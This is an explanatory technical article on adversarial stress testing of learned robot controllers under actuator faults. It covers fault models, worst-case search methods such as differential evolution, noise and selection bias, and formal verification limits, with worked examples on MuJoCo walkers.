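# Adversarial stress testing of robot controllers under actuator faults

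## What is an actuator fault, and why look for the worst one?

An actuator is the motor and transmission that move one joint of a robot. An actuator fault is any lasting difference between the action the robot's controller commands and the action the actuator carries out. Motors overheat and weaken, gears wear and jam, and the controller usually keeps issuing commands as if the actuator were healthy. Adversarial stress testing is used to find out how badly a robot can perform under such faults. A search program tries many faults of limited size on a simulated robot and keeps the ones that make the controller perform worst. Researchers have used it mostly on walking robots whose controllers are neural networks, and since 2025 also on robot arms.

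### From sensor reading to motion

A controller runs in a loop. Sensors measure the angle and speed of each joint and the tilt and rotation of the body. The controller, which the learning literature calls the policy, turns these readings into an action, a list of numbers with one entry per actuator. The actuators turn the action into torque (turning force at the joint), the limbs move, and the sensors measure the new posture. An actuator fault disrupts the step from action to torque, where the controller usually has no sensor, so only the fault's effect appears in the readings a moment later, for example as a knee that has bent less than usual.

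The numbers in the action can mean two different things. A torque policy commands torque directly. A position policy commands a target angle for each joint, and a simpler low-level controller then works out the torque. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, found that most work on four-legged robots takes the position route. The low-level part is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which computes

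τ = k_p (a − θ) − k_d ω

where a is the target angle, θ the measured angle, ω the joint's speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. The policy can then run slowly, at about 50 Hz, while the PD controller updates the torque about 1,000 times a second. A torque policy has to run at the faster rate itself. The joint does not actually arrive at the target angle. The target works more like the anchor of a spring with a damper, and according to *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) this makes position control inherently stable once the gains are right, whereas direct torque can let a light leg in mid-air run away.

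The same fault therefore affects the two designs differently. Suppose a motor delivers only 70% of the torque it should. Under a torque policy, the joint receives 30% less torque, and nothing makes up the shortfall until the policy responds to the changed motion. Under a position policy, the joint sags further from its target, which increases the gap a − θ, and the PD controller raises the torque at its next update. Within its torque limit, the weak motor behaves like a softer spring, so a joint holding a steady load comes to rest with a gap 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as large as before.

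The effect of a fault also depends on where the tester applies the loss. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) multiplies each entry of the action by a "health" value h between 0 and 1. In a torque-controlled robot, h = 0 leaves the joint limp. In a position-controlled robot, h multiplies the offset from a default pose, so at h = 0 the target becomes the default angle and the PD controller holds the joint there at full strength. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026), which uses a 68 kg quadruped under position control, instead scales the PD controller's output torque, so a value of zero lets the joint swing freely. Both position-control set-ups count as the complete loss of an actuator, but only the leg with the held joint can still bear weight.

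### Learned controllers and the robots used to test them

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives the state (the robot's posture and motion) and issues an action, then receives a new state and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. An episode is one run of the task, from the start to a time limit or a fall, and the episodic reward is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy's neural network so that this sum rises on average. In online learning, the policy gathers experience by acting while it trains. Offline learning uses only a fixed set of recorded experience, and the training method typically keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, which seldom include those of a robot compensating for a weak motor.

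The usual test robots come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of benchmark tasks for reinforcement learning, and are simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their task is to walk or run forward. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward formulas for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, and *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) gives the one for Humanoid. In the table, *v* is the forward speed, *a* is the action and *f* is the contact forces.

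| Robot | Body | Actuators | Reward per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, moving in a vertical plane | 3 | v − 0.001‖a‖² + 1 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and two legs, moving in a vertical plane | 6 | v − 0.1‖a‖² + 1 |
| Ant | Four legs | 8 | v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖f‖² + 1 |
| Humanoid | Two legs, torso and arms | 17 | 3v − 0.1‖a‖² − 0.0000005‖f‖² + 5 |

The constant at the end is a bonus for staying up. A Hopper that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode would score about 1,000, so a score of a few hundred nearly always means it fell early. A Humanoid that stood still would score about 5,000, so its score depends more on not falling and less on speed than Hopper's does.

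These simulated robots take torque commands, as most locomotion benchmarks do according to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), but physical quadrupeds mostly take position targets. Position control usually gives a physical robot a spring-like correction that the simulated Ant lacks, so a fault that makes the Ant fall may not make a physical robot fall, even if the simulator is accurate.

### The main kinds of fault

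Engineers distinguish a handful of ways in which an actuator can depart from its command:

- Lost torque: the actuator delivers only part of the commanded torque, for instance because the motor has weakened.
- Locked joint: broken gears or a jammed transmission hold the joint at one angle or within a narrow range.
- Free-swinging joint: the motor delivers no torque, and the joint turns under gravity and outside loads.
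- Constant bias: the actuator adds the same offset to every command, even to a command of zero.
- Delay: the right torque arrives late.
- Saturation: the motor reaches a ceiling, and larger commands have no further effect.
- Friction: bearings and gears resist the motion and absorb small commands entirely.
- Backlash: play between worn gear teeth leaves the joint unmoved for a moment whenever the motor reverses.

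A healthy actuator also has some delay, some friction and a torque limit. These become faults when they are worse than those in the controller's training or those its designers allowed for.

Research on legged robots has focused on joints that lock or swing freely, which *Saving the Limping* (2022) describes as the most common failures. A locked joint can still hold up the body. In *FT-WBC* (2026), on legged robots that also handle objects, a locked joint can still move 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) in either direction. *Adaptive Control Strategy for Quadruped Robots in Actuator Degradation Scenarios* (2023) treats a joint that no longer responds at all as the harder case.

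### The test formula

Most worst-case searches do not model these mechanisms one by one. They use a single formula:

a′ = (1 + δ) ⊙ a, with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every actuator i

Here a is the commanded action, a′ is the executed action, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The perturbation δ is a vector with one number per actuator, and the perturbation strength ε is the largest absolute value any of those numbers may have. A joint delivers 70% of its commanded torque when its entry in δ is −0.3, and 130% when it is +0.3. If Hopper's policy commands (0.5, −0.2, 0.4) and the perturbation is (−0.3, 0, +0.3), the robot executes (0.35, −0.2, 0.52). Ayabe and colleagues set ε to 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and to 0.5 for most of their tests on Ant, and kept δ constant throughout each episode.

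Otomo and colleagues include values above 100% because they count modelling error, as well as physical failure, as a cause of faults. If the designer's motor model understates the torque, the real joint will overshoot every command. Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent formula, with joint health h = 1 + δ, but do not allow h to exceed 1.

The formula covers lost torque and miscalibration well, but not other faults on the list. It cannot produce a bias, because multiplying a command of zero gives zero, and no fixed factor produces a delay or a locked joint. A free-swinging joint would need δ = −1, far outside the usual limits.

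### Random, worst-case and physical faults

The tester still has to choose a value for each δ_i in the formula. One option is to draw the values at random between −ε and ε, run many episodes with a fresh draw each time, and take the mean reward. This measures average performance over that range of faults, but it can hide rare failures. For example, an Ant controller might fail only when the δ_i values for four particular actuators are all in the most harmful tenth of their range. A random draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing that combination. A test with 1,000 random faults would miss it about nine times in ten, and a single hit would barely change the mean.

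Worst-case testing goes after such combinations directly. The search looks for the δ that makes the expected episodic reward as low as possible:

minimise over δ: E[ Σ_t R(s_t, a_t + δ ⊙ a_t) ], subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε

where R is the reward for one step and s_t the state at time t. Otomo and colleagues estimate the expectation by averaging 100 simulated walks per candidate, and use differential evolution, a method that mixes good candidates to make better ones, to choose what to try next. The search needs only the reward totals. It does not need access to the neural network, so the same procedure works on any controller that runs in a simulator.

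A low reward found this way reveals a hidden weakness but not how often it will matter, because wear isn't aimed at the most damaging combination of joints. The result also depends on ε, which the tester chooses. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) notes that its simulated adversary, given enough strength, can always prevent the robot from doing its task. Finding a damaging fault demonstrates a failure in that simulator, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, since the search may have been poor.

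To learn how a robot will behave in service, a tester needs physical fault models (equations for known mechanisms such as friction or a dead motor) and some idea of how often and how severely each fault occurs. Gathering this information is harder than assuming a uniform distribution. The worst-case search can at least narrow the work by identifying the few joints and combinations for which someone should collect physical data.

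### What "adversarial" means here

The word "adversarial" comes from image recognition, where researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture make a neural network misclassify it. In computer security, the word implies an attacker. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on learned controllers and sorts them by target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the policy. Actuator tests belong under actions, but they involve no attacker. Otomo and colleagues attribute their perturbations to modelling error, noise or physical failure "rather than intentional attacks", and propose using the search to diagnose problems before a robot falls.

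An actuator fault also differs from a sensor error. With a bad sensor, the policy responds to a false picture of the robot, but the motors carry out its commands correctly. Designers can defend against small sensor errors by training the policy so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Ayabe and colleagues point out that this defense does not carry over to actuator faults. The policy has to change its command to compensate for the fault. For example, to get the intended torque from a joint with δ = −0.3, it must command about 1.4 times as much.

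Unlike a push, which acts from outside at some point on the body regardless of what the controller is doing, a multiplicative fault scales with the control effort. It is therefore largest when the joint works hardest, and it recurs with every stride.

### Where the method came from

Designing for the worst disturbance is older than robot learning. Robust control took shape in the late 1970s, as engineers began to account explicitly for modeling errors in their designs. One branch, H∞ control, bounds how strongly the worst possible disturbance can affect the system's output.

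Pinto and colleagues brought the idea into robot learning in 2017. They trained two neural networks in alternation, a controller for the robot and an adversary that pushes the robot and earns exactly the reward the controller loses. The adversary applied force to the foot in Hopper and to the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah, but it did not impair the motors.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary alter the robot's commands. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α. In the other, the robot executes a blend, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the policy's action and ā is the adversary's. They compare the first to a sudden shove and the second to a steady force such as extra weight, so they distinguish action faults from pushes less sharply than the formula with δ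 does. But *Taming the Adversary* (2026) still separates adversaries that apply outside forces from those that alter the action, and argues that altering the action suits uncertain actions better than lasting changes in the robot's dynamics. A fixed actuator fault involves both an uncertain action and a lasting change in dynamics.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) were the first to search for harmful joint failures, in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, using a three-fingered robot hand and a quadruped. Their program disables each joint in turn, keeps the one whose loss lowers the reward most, and then looks for the joint that does the most harm when disabled along with it. This greedy procedure can miss the worst combination, which they accepted because trying every combination would take far longer. In their tests, each joint either worked or was stuck,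 and the controller was told which joints were stuck.

In 2022, Otomo and colleagues replaced that all-or-nothing damage with the graded factor 1 + δ, held fixed for the whole episode, and searched for harmful values on Ant and Humanoid. An earlier search by Lee and colleagues had let the perturbation change over time. In 2024, the Chiba University group behind the graded formula applied it to policies trained offline. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) then trained policies on the faults that the search finds.

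## How is the most harmful fixed fault found?

For a very simple system, anyone can find the most harmful fixed fault with pencil and paper. Let x be the tilt of a body, which the controller tries to bring to zero, and let x′ be the tilt one time step later:

x′ = 1.2x + (1 + δ)u

Without control (u = 0), the tilt grows by 20% per step. The controller issues the command u = −x, and δ is the actuator fault. Substituting the command gives

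x′ = (0.2 − δ)x

With a healthy actuator, the tilt shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. A fault δ changes this factor from 0.2 to 0.2 − δ, and the tilt still decays to zero as long as the factor is between −1 and 1, which means −0.8 < δ < 1.2.

When the perturbation strength ε is 0.5, the factor ranges from −0.3 at δ = +0.5 to 0.7 at δ = −0.5, so the worst fault is the one that halves the motor's torque. The tilt then takes 13 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value, compared with 3 for a healthy motor. If δ is instead drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, the size of the factor averages 0.29, which is not much worse than the healthy 0.2. Some faults help, and at δ = +0.2 the tilt vanishes in one step.

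Nobody can write down such a formula for a simulated walking robot, because its feet strike and leave the ground and its policy is a neural network. The tester sees only the total reward from each episode. This total varies between episodes because the starting state varies and many policies sample their actions randomly. The tester therefore has to search for the lowest expected reward using noisy scores and no gradient (the slopes that would show which changes to δ lower the reward).

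### Three search methods

Otomo and colleagues compared three ways of finding the most harmful fixed fault. In each, a candidate δ's score C(δ) is the mean reward of 100 simulated walks.

Random search draws every δ_i uniformly between −ε and ε, scores the result and keeps the fault with the lowest score so far. It differs from an ordinary random-fault test only in reporting the lowest score instead of the mean. The draws are independent, so rare combinations take a long time to turn up. The worst fault that Otomo and colleagues found on the four-legged Ant, with ε = 0.5, had six of the eight joints at +0.33 or higher. A uniform draw puts those six joints in that range about once in 41,000 attempts.

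Finite-difference descent starts from the healthy robot, δ = 0. It raises the entry for one joint by a small amount h, scores the robot again, and estimates the slope for that joint as

g_i = (C(δ with δ_i raised by h) − C(δ)) / h

After doing this for every joint, it divides the slopes by their largest absolute value, moves δ a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward, and clips any entry that has left the allowed range. Each move takes nine scores on Ant, or 900 episodes.

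This method is very sensitive to noise. If each score is typically off by 100 points and h is 0.05, the difference between two scores is off by about 140 points. Dividing by h turns that into an error of about 2,800 in the slope, enough to hide the effect of a joint whose whole range changes the score by only a few hundred points. Descent can also stop at the wrong place. In the tilt example, it moves correctly from δ = 0 to −0.5, but from +0.3 it would move to +0.5 and stay there, where the factor is only −0.3.

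Differential evolution works with a whole population of candidates, 120 of them for Ant. The first generation is random. In each later generation the program takes every member in turn (the target) and builds one competitor for it (the trial):

1. Mutation: it adds a scaled difference between two randomly chosen members to the best candidate so far, v = δ_best + F(δ_r1 − δ_r2), where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
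2. Crossover: for each joint, the trial takes the value from the mutant v with probability 0.7 and otherwise keeps the target's value. One randomly chosen joint always takes the mutant's value, so that the trial is never a plain copy.
3. Clipping: it sets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε.
4. Selection: it runs 100 episodes with the trial, which replaces the target if its mean reward is equal or lower.

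Here is one update with invented numbers, for a robot with three joints and ε = 0.3:

| | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, δ_best | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Random member, δ_r1 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Random member, δ_r2 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mutant v, with F = 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Target | −0.25 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Crossover takes the value from | mutant | target | mutant |
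| Trial after clipping | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

If the trial scores 1,480 and the target 1,720, the trial replaces the target. It becomes the new δ_best only if its score is also lower than the current best score.

The members start far apart, so the differences between them are large and the trials spread widely. As the population gathers in a harmful region, these differences shrink and the search automatically becomes finer. *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (2022) applies the same procedure to the length and thickness of a simulated walker's limbs rather than to torque.

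### Ant and Humanoid

Otomo and colleagues tried the three searches on Ant and on the 17-joint Humanoid. They had trained both controllers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used online method. Each search had 1,250 minutes of computing time for Ant and 2,250 minutes for Humanoid. Differential evolution reached the lowest reward on Ant, and did so fastest, but it did no better than random search on Humanoid.

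They then ran differential evolution with ε from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and tested the fault found at each strength on 1,000 episodes. Ant's reward fell sharply at ε = 0.3 and above, while Humanoid's hardly changed at any strength.

The worst fault for Ant at ε = 0.5 raised the torque on three legs and left the fourth almost unchanged, which unbalanced the walk. The 120 candidates in the final population concentrated on the hip and ankle of one leg, and the animation shows that Ant walks mainly with this leg. An engineer can learn more about a gait's weak point from this agreement among candidates than from the single best candidate, whose smaller entries may be due to chance.

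Otomo and colleagues offer two untested explanations for Humanoid's apparent robustness. It falls often during training, so it may have learned how not to fall. It also has fewer feet on the ground than Ant, so changes in joint torque may affect its walk less. A third possibility is that the search was too weak. Differential evolution may have tied with random search because 17 joints were too many for the time available. Their conclusion that Humanoid is robust assumes instead that there is no harmful fault in the allowed range. The reward may also hide some damage, since a Humanoid that walked more slowly without falling would keep its large bonus for staying up.

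The outcome also depends on the fault strength ε, which the tester sets. Ayabe and colleagues chose their values by running the search at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 on policies trained offline. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, they chose the strength beyond which stronger faults did little further harm. For Ant, they chose a strength at which the reward had dropped below zero. This procedure ensures that the worst fault does visible harm, but it doesn't use measurements of how much torque a real motor loses.

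### Searching over broken joints

If each joint either works or is stuck, there are finitely many faults, and a program could try them all. The robot hand of Yang and colleagues has nine joints, which gives 36 possible pairs of broken joints and 512 combinations of any number. Their greedy search finds the most harmful single joint to break, then keeps it broken while looking for the next. It finds a harmful pair in 9 + 8 = 17 tests, while trying every pair takes 36. The difference grows quickly. For three faults among twelve joints, the greedy search needs 33 tests and the full search needs 220.

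The greedy search fails when two joints can stand in for each other. The following invented scores are for four of the nine joints, on a task where the healthy robot scores 100:

| Broken joint | Alone | With A | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | – | 50 | 45 | 48 |
| B | 70 | 50 | – | 40 | 55 |
| C | 75 | 45 | 40 | – | 10 |
| D | 80 | 48 | 55 | 10 | – |

A fault in joint A does the most harm alone, so the search keeps it and then adds C, which lowers the score to 45. The worst pair, C and D, lowers the score to 10, but the search never tests them together because each joint makes up for a fault in the other, so neither fault looks harmful alone.

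Yang and colleagues can accept such misses because they use the search during training, where it has to run again after every batch of episodes, and the controller still learns from a fault that is hard but not the most harmful. They also report that a full search would not have improved performance much. The shortcut is harder to defend in a safety test, because the tester is looking for pairs like C and D.

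Some recent work on fault tolerance does not search for the worst fault. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests a selected set of fault conditions, treated as representative of the rest, to limit the number of experiments. *FT-WBC* draws its training faults at random and gradually shifts them towards complete loss of torque. In 95% of the faulty episodes, it weakens all three joints of a single leg. Both choices take little computation and are easy to interpret, but they reflect what the designers expected to go wrong. Training mostly on faults within one leg gives the controller little practice with faults across legs, such as a weak hip on one side and a weak knee on the other, which a worst-case search could try.

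### The cost of a search

Ayabe and colleagues ran differential evolution on Ant for 30 generations, with 120 candidates per generation and 100 episodes per candidate, for a total of 360,000 episodes. Read literally, their procedure scores both the target and the trial in every generation, so a program that re-runs the target instead of storing its old score needs about twice as many. An episode lasts up to 1,000 time steps, so 360,000 episodes take at most 360 million steps. The same researchers trained some of their online controllers for little more than 3 million steps, so finding the worst fault for a controller can take about a hundred times as much simulation as training it.

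The search would be impractical on a physical robot. At one minute per walk, 360,000 walks would take 250 days without a break, and many would end in a fall.

Most of the search effort goes into testing each candidate 100 times, but some candidates need fewer tests. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a rule that repeats a candidate's test only until the standard error of its mean result, the typical error in that mean, falls below a threshold. A candidate that makes the robot fall within a second every time would need only a few episodes.

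### Noisy scores

Testing each fault in too few episodes makes the search choose wrongly. Suppose one fault lowers Ant's true mean reward to 3,000, another lowers it to 3,200, and single-episode rewards under each fault have a standard deviation of 1,700. (Ayabe and colleagues measured about 1,750 for a PPO-trained Ant under its worst fault.) With 10 episodes per fault, the less harmful fault gets the lower average reward about 40% of the time. This falls to about 20% with 100 episodes, and with 1,000 it almost never happens.

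Differential evolution is vulnerable to these mistakes because its selection step always keeps whichever of two candidates has the better score. *Cooperative coevolutionary Modified Differential Evolution with Distance-based Selection for Large-Scale Optimization Problems* (2022) replaces that rule with one that sometimes accepts the candidate with the worse score, since under noise it may be the better one. The version that Otomo and colleagues use is also vulnerable because every mutant starts from δ_best, so if that candidate scored best by luck, the whole population moves towards it.

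A second effect distorts the result even if the search works well. The candidate with the lowest score is usually harmful, but chance in its 100 episodes has usually lowered its score further, so the score exaggerates the harm. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the reverse case in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated.

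The size of the bias depends on the number of candidates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about 0.85 standard errors for 3 equally good options and about 2 for 30. In the Ant example, a mean over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 175 points. If 30 faults all had a true mean of 2,650, the lowest score among them would be about 2,300. A search with thousands of candidates has more chances to produce a misleadingly low score, but the bias doesn't grow in proportion, because most candidates are too mild to score lowest by chance.

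Testing the selected fault again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new mean removes the bias. Those episodes played no part in choosing the fault, so their mean is not biased low. The 1,000 test episodes that Otomo and colleagues ran serve this purpose, as do those of Ayabe and colleagues, and they also reduce the standard error to about 55 points. The tester has to report the new mean whatever it is, because re-testing ten finalists and reporting the lowest would reintroduce the bias on a smaller scale. A fresh test also cannot recover a more harmful fault that the search discarded because the robot happened to walk well when that fault was tried.

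Where running fresh episodes is impractical, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards what the tester expected beforehand, moving noisier estimates further.

Researchers disagree about whether to re-test candidates during the search as well as at the end. *Half a billion simulations* (2015), which fitted a model of human settlements with an evolutionary search, also ran 100 simulations per candidate, but some candidates still scored well by luck. It therefore used one evaluation in every hundred to re-score an old candidate. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) finds that re-scoring the current solution at every step makes simple search methods much worse, because a good solution eventually gets an unlucky score and is replaced by an inferior one. That analysis covers simpler algorithms than differential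 evolution, so its result may not hold for the search for actuator faults. It also gives no reason to skip the fresh test at the end, which takes place after the search and so cannot mislead it.

### Why a search cannot prove safety

Even with perfect scores, a search gives only an upper bound on the worst-case reward. If it finds a fault that lowers the reward to 2,650, the worst-case reward is 2,650 or lower, but the search doesn't show how much lower.

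Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the search for a failing case falsification. They contrast it with formal verification, which uses a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but scales badly because it has to cover every possible course of events. Proving the same for a black box might take infinitely many samples. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still treats falsification as a way to find counterexamples, not to prove safety.

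Falsification in this sense needs a pass-or-fail requirement, such as "the torso never touches the ground". The reward is less specific, since a low total can come from a fall or a slow walk. Corso and colleagues describe cost functions that measure how close a run came to breaking the requirement, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. For a legged robot, the torso's lowest height during the walk would serve the same purpose and would direct the search towards falls rather than slow walks.

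Random testing can support a weaker kind of assurance. If a robot completes 300 episodes without falling, each with a new random fault, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such episodes end in a fall, though the worst fault may be among them. A differential evolution run cannot support this kind of claim, because each candidate fault depends on the ones before it.

### What formal methods can prove

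Control engineers have long had a tool for faults of the form 1 + δ, provided that the system is linear and time-invariant, meaning that its response is proportional to its inputs and follows the same rules at all times. They put the δ_i on the diagonal of a matrix Δ and describe the rest of the loop, controller included, by a matrix M. The loop reaches the edge of instability when the matrix I − MΔ becomes singular (impossible to invert). The structured singular value, μ, is defined by

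1/μ(M) = the size of the smallest Δ for which I − MΔ is singular

In the tilt example, the smallest fault that makes the loop unstable is δ = −0.8, so 1/μ is 0.8 at the most critical frequency. This proves without simulation that the loop stays stable for every fault with ε below 0.8. *Modeling, robust control synthesis and worst-case analysis for an on-orbit servicing mission* (2022) uses the same analysis for a large flexible spacecraft, where one block of Δ covers changes in actuator gain.

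Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, as *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) notes, so no known algorithm stays fast as the number of uncertain entries grows. Engineers instead compute upper and lower bounds. According to *A novel iterative method to approximate structured singular values* (2016), an upper bound on μ guarantees stability, while a lower bound guarantees that some allowed fault causes instability, and often yields that fault. The lower bound therefore serves as a worst-case search, and the upper bound adds a stability guarantee that a search cannot give. In practice, as *dkpy* (2025) explains, engineers check the upper bound on a grid of frequencies. A walking robot with a neural network controller is not linear. An engineer could approximate it as linear around one posture, but the guarantee would then apply to the approximation and not to the full walk.

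A second line of theory deals with faults far more severe than a factor 1 + δ. In 2021, for example, the newly docked Nauka module misfired its thrusters, and the International Space Station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, ask when a system can still reach its target although some actuators produce arbitrary outputs anywhere in their range. They calculate how much control the healthy actuators have left after canceling the worst the faulty ones can do. If two thrusters push along the same line with strengths 3 and 1, losing control of the weaker one leaves 2 units for steering, and losing control of the stronger one leaves none. When the remaining control can push in every direction of the system's state, the system can always return to rest if and only if it does not diverge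 exponentially when left uncontrolled.

Bouvier and Ornik's condition is exact, but it holds for linear systems and assumes sensors that report each actuator's output in real time. It determines whether any control could cope with the fault, while a worst-case search tests only the policy the robot has. If no control could cope, retraining the policy would not help. Most legged robots would fail the condition as it stands, even with mild faults, because an upright body tips further over when left uncontrolled, and no limited torque can recover it from every possible tilt.

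Reachability analysis, which can handle neural networks, computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach from a given range of starting states under a given range of disturbances. If the set never includes a fall, the robot is safe within the model. However, the computed set is usually too large. In the tilt example with ε = 0.5, the factor lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so a starting tilt between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes a tilt between −0.33 and 0.77 after one step. A simple calculation that lets the factor change between steps gives a range of −0.23 to 0.54 after two steps. But a fixed fault multiplies by the same factor twice, and a square is never negative, so the true range is 0 to 0.54. Over a long walk, this excess can build up until the set includes falls that no fault would cause.

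*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early work on neural controllers suffered heavily from this problem. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at controllers with hundreds of neurons. The range of systems has since widened. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers robot manipulation and quadrotor tasks, with states of up to 72 numbers.

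Walking is harder because each footfall changes the dynamics abruptly. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) certifies a set of states that a model walker, moving in a vertical plane, never leaves once inside. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) handles MuJoCo's Hopper, but its sets contain the true states only with a chosen probability. Such guarantees usually assume that the robot in service behaves like the one that supplied the data, which is no longer true if a motor has since weakened.

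## What changes when the fault may vary from moment to moment?

A fixed fault on the eight-joint Ant is a list of eight numbers. If the fault may change at every time step, a 1,000-step episode needs 8,000 numbers, and each can be chosen to suit the robot's posture at that moment. With the same limit ε, the worst time-varying fault does at least as much harm as the worst fixed one, because the allowed sequences include every fixed fault.

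A varying fault sometimes does no more harm than the worst fixed fault. In the tilt example with ε = 0.5, this is because halving the motor's torque is the most harmful choice at every step. Other systems withstand every fixed fault but fail under a varying one.

### A fault that harms only by switching

Take two joints whose errors, x₁ and x₂, drive each other:

x₁′ = 0.6(1 + d)x₂

x₂′ = 0.6(1 − d)x₁

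In matrix form this is x′ = Mx with M = [[0, 0.6(1 + d)], [0.6(1 − d), 0]]. The fault d lies between −1 and 1 and shifts strength from one actuator to the other, roughly as if two motors shared a power supply. If d stays fixed, every two steps multiply each error by 0.36(1 − d²). This factor is never more than 0.36, so the errors shrink toward zero for every value of d. When d = 1 or d = −1, they reach zero after two steps.

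The error can grow when d alternates between its two extremes. Starting from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a step with d = 1 changes the errors to (1.2, 0), and a step with d = −1 then changes them to (0, 1.44). Each pair of steps multiplies the error by 1.44, so after 20 steps it is 38 times its original size.

The harm depends entirely on the timing. If the sequence had begun with d = −1, the error would have vanished on the first step. A program that picked d = 1 or d = −1 at random would keep the error from vanishing for 20 steps only about once in a million attempts.

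The example also depends on the two actuators being unable to gain strength at once. If they could, a fixed fault would do the same damage. The extra damage a varying fault can do therefore depends on which fixed faults the tester allows.

A larger set of faults is also harder to search. Differential evolution already struggled with Humanoid's 17 numbers, so a search over time-varying faults may well find a milder fault than a search over fixed ones would have. Researchers have dealt with this by computing each perturbation from the controller's gradients or by training a second neural network to choose it.

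### Myopic and look-ahead attacks

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, took the gradient route. They add the perturbation to the command instead of multiplying, so it can move a motor even when the command is zero. Their myopic attack treats each time step separately:

minimise over δ_t: R(s_t, a_t + δ_t) + Σ_{j>t} R(s_j, a_j), subject to ‖δ_t‖ ≤ b

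The budget b limits the combined size of the perturbation across all actuators at each step. The attack program moves the command slightly in the direction that lowers the expected reward, then shrinks the perturbation to fit the budget. One way of shrinking it concentrates the perturbation on a few actuators, and another spreads it over all of them.

The attack has no formula for the true future reward, so it uses the controller's own network as a stand-in. Some controllers estimate the reward that will follow each action. A PPO controller instead gives each possible command a probability. The attack assumes that probable commands are good ones, so it pushes the robot towards commands that the controller would seldom issue.

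The look-ahead attack plans over the next H steps under a single budget B:

minimise over δ_t, …, δ_{t+H}: Σ_{j=t}^{t+H} R(s_j, a_j + δ_j) + Σ_{j>t+H} R(s_j, a_j), subject to ‖(δ_t, …, δ_{t+H})‖ ≤ B

At each time step the program does the following:

1. It runs a copy of the controller and simulator for the remaining steps of the window.
2. It computes a perturbation for each of those steps from the gradient.
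3. It scales the whole sequence down to fit what is left of B.
4. It applies only the first perturbation to the real run, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans again with a window one step shorter.

Some invented numbers show how the two attacks spend the same allowance, B = 3 over five steps, or b = 0.6 per step:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size the gradient suggests | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
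| Myopic attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Look-ahead attack | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.0 |

The look-ahead plan here subtracts 0.6 from every suggested size and sets negative results to zero. It saves its budget for the two steps where the robot is most vulnerable, while the myopic attack cannot carry unused budget over to later steps.

In the published procedure, the copy advances under the controller's normal commands. The plan therefore accounts for where the robot was heading, but not for how earlier perturbations in the plan will change the motion. Replanning at every step partly compensates for this.

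Both attacks need the controller's network weights, a copy of its training simulator and the ability to alter its commands. An engineer testing a controller built in-house has all three, but a customer testing a purchased robot may not.

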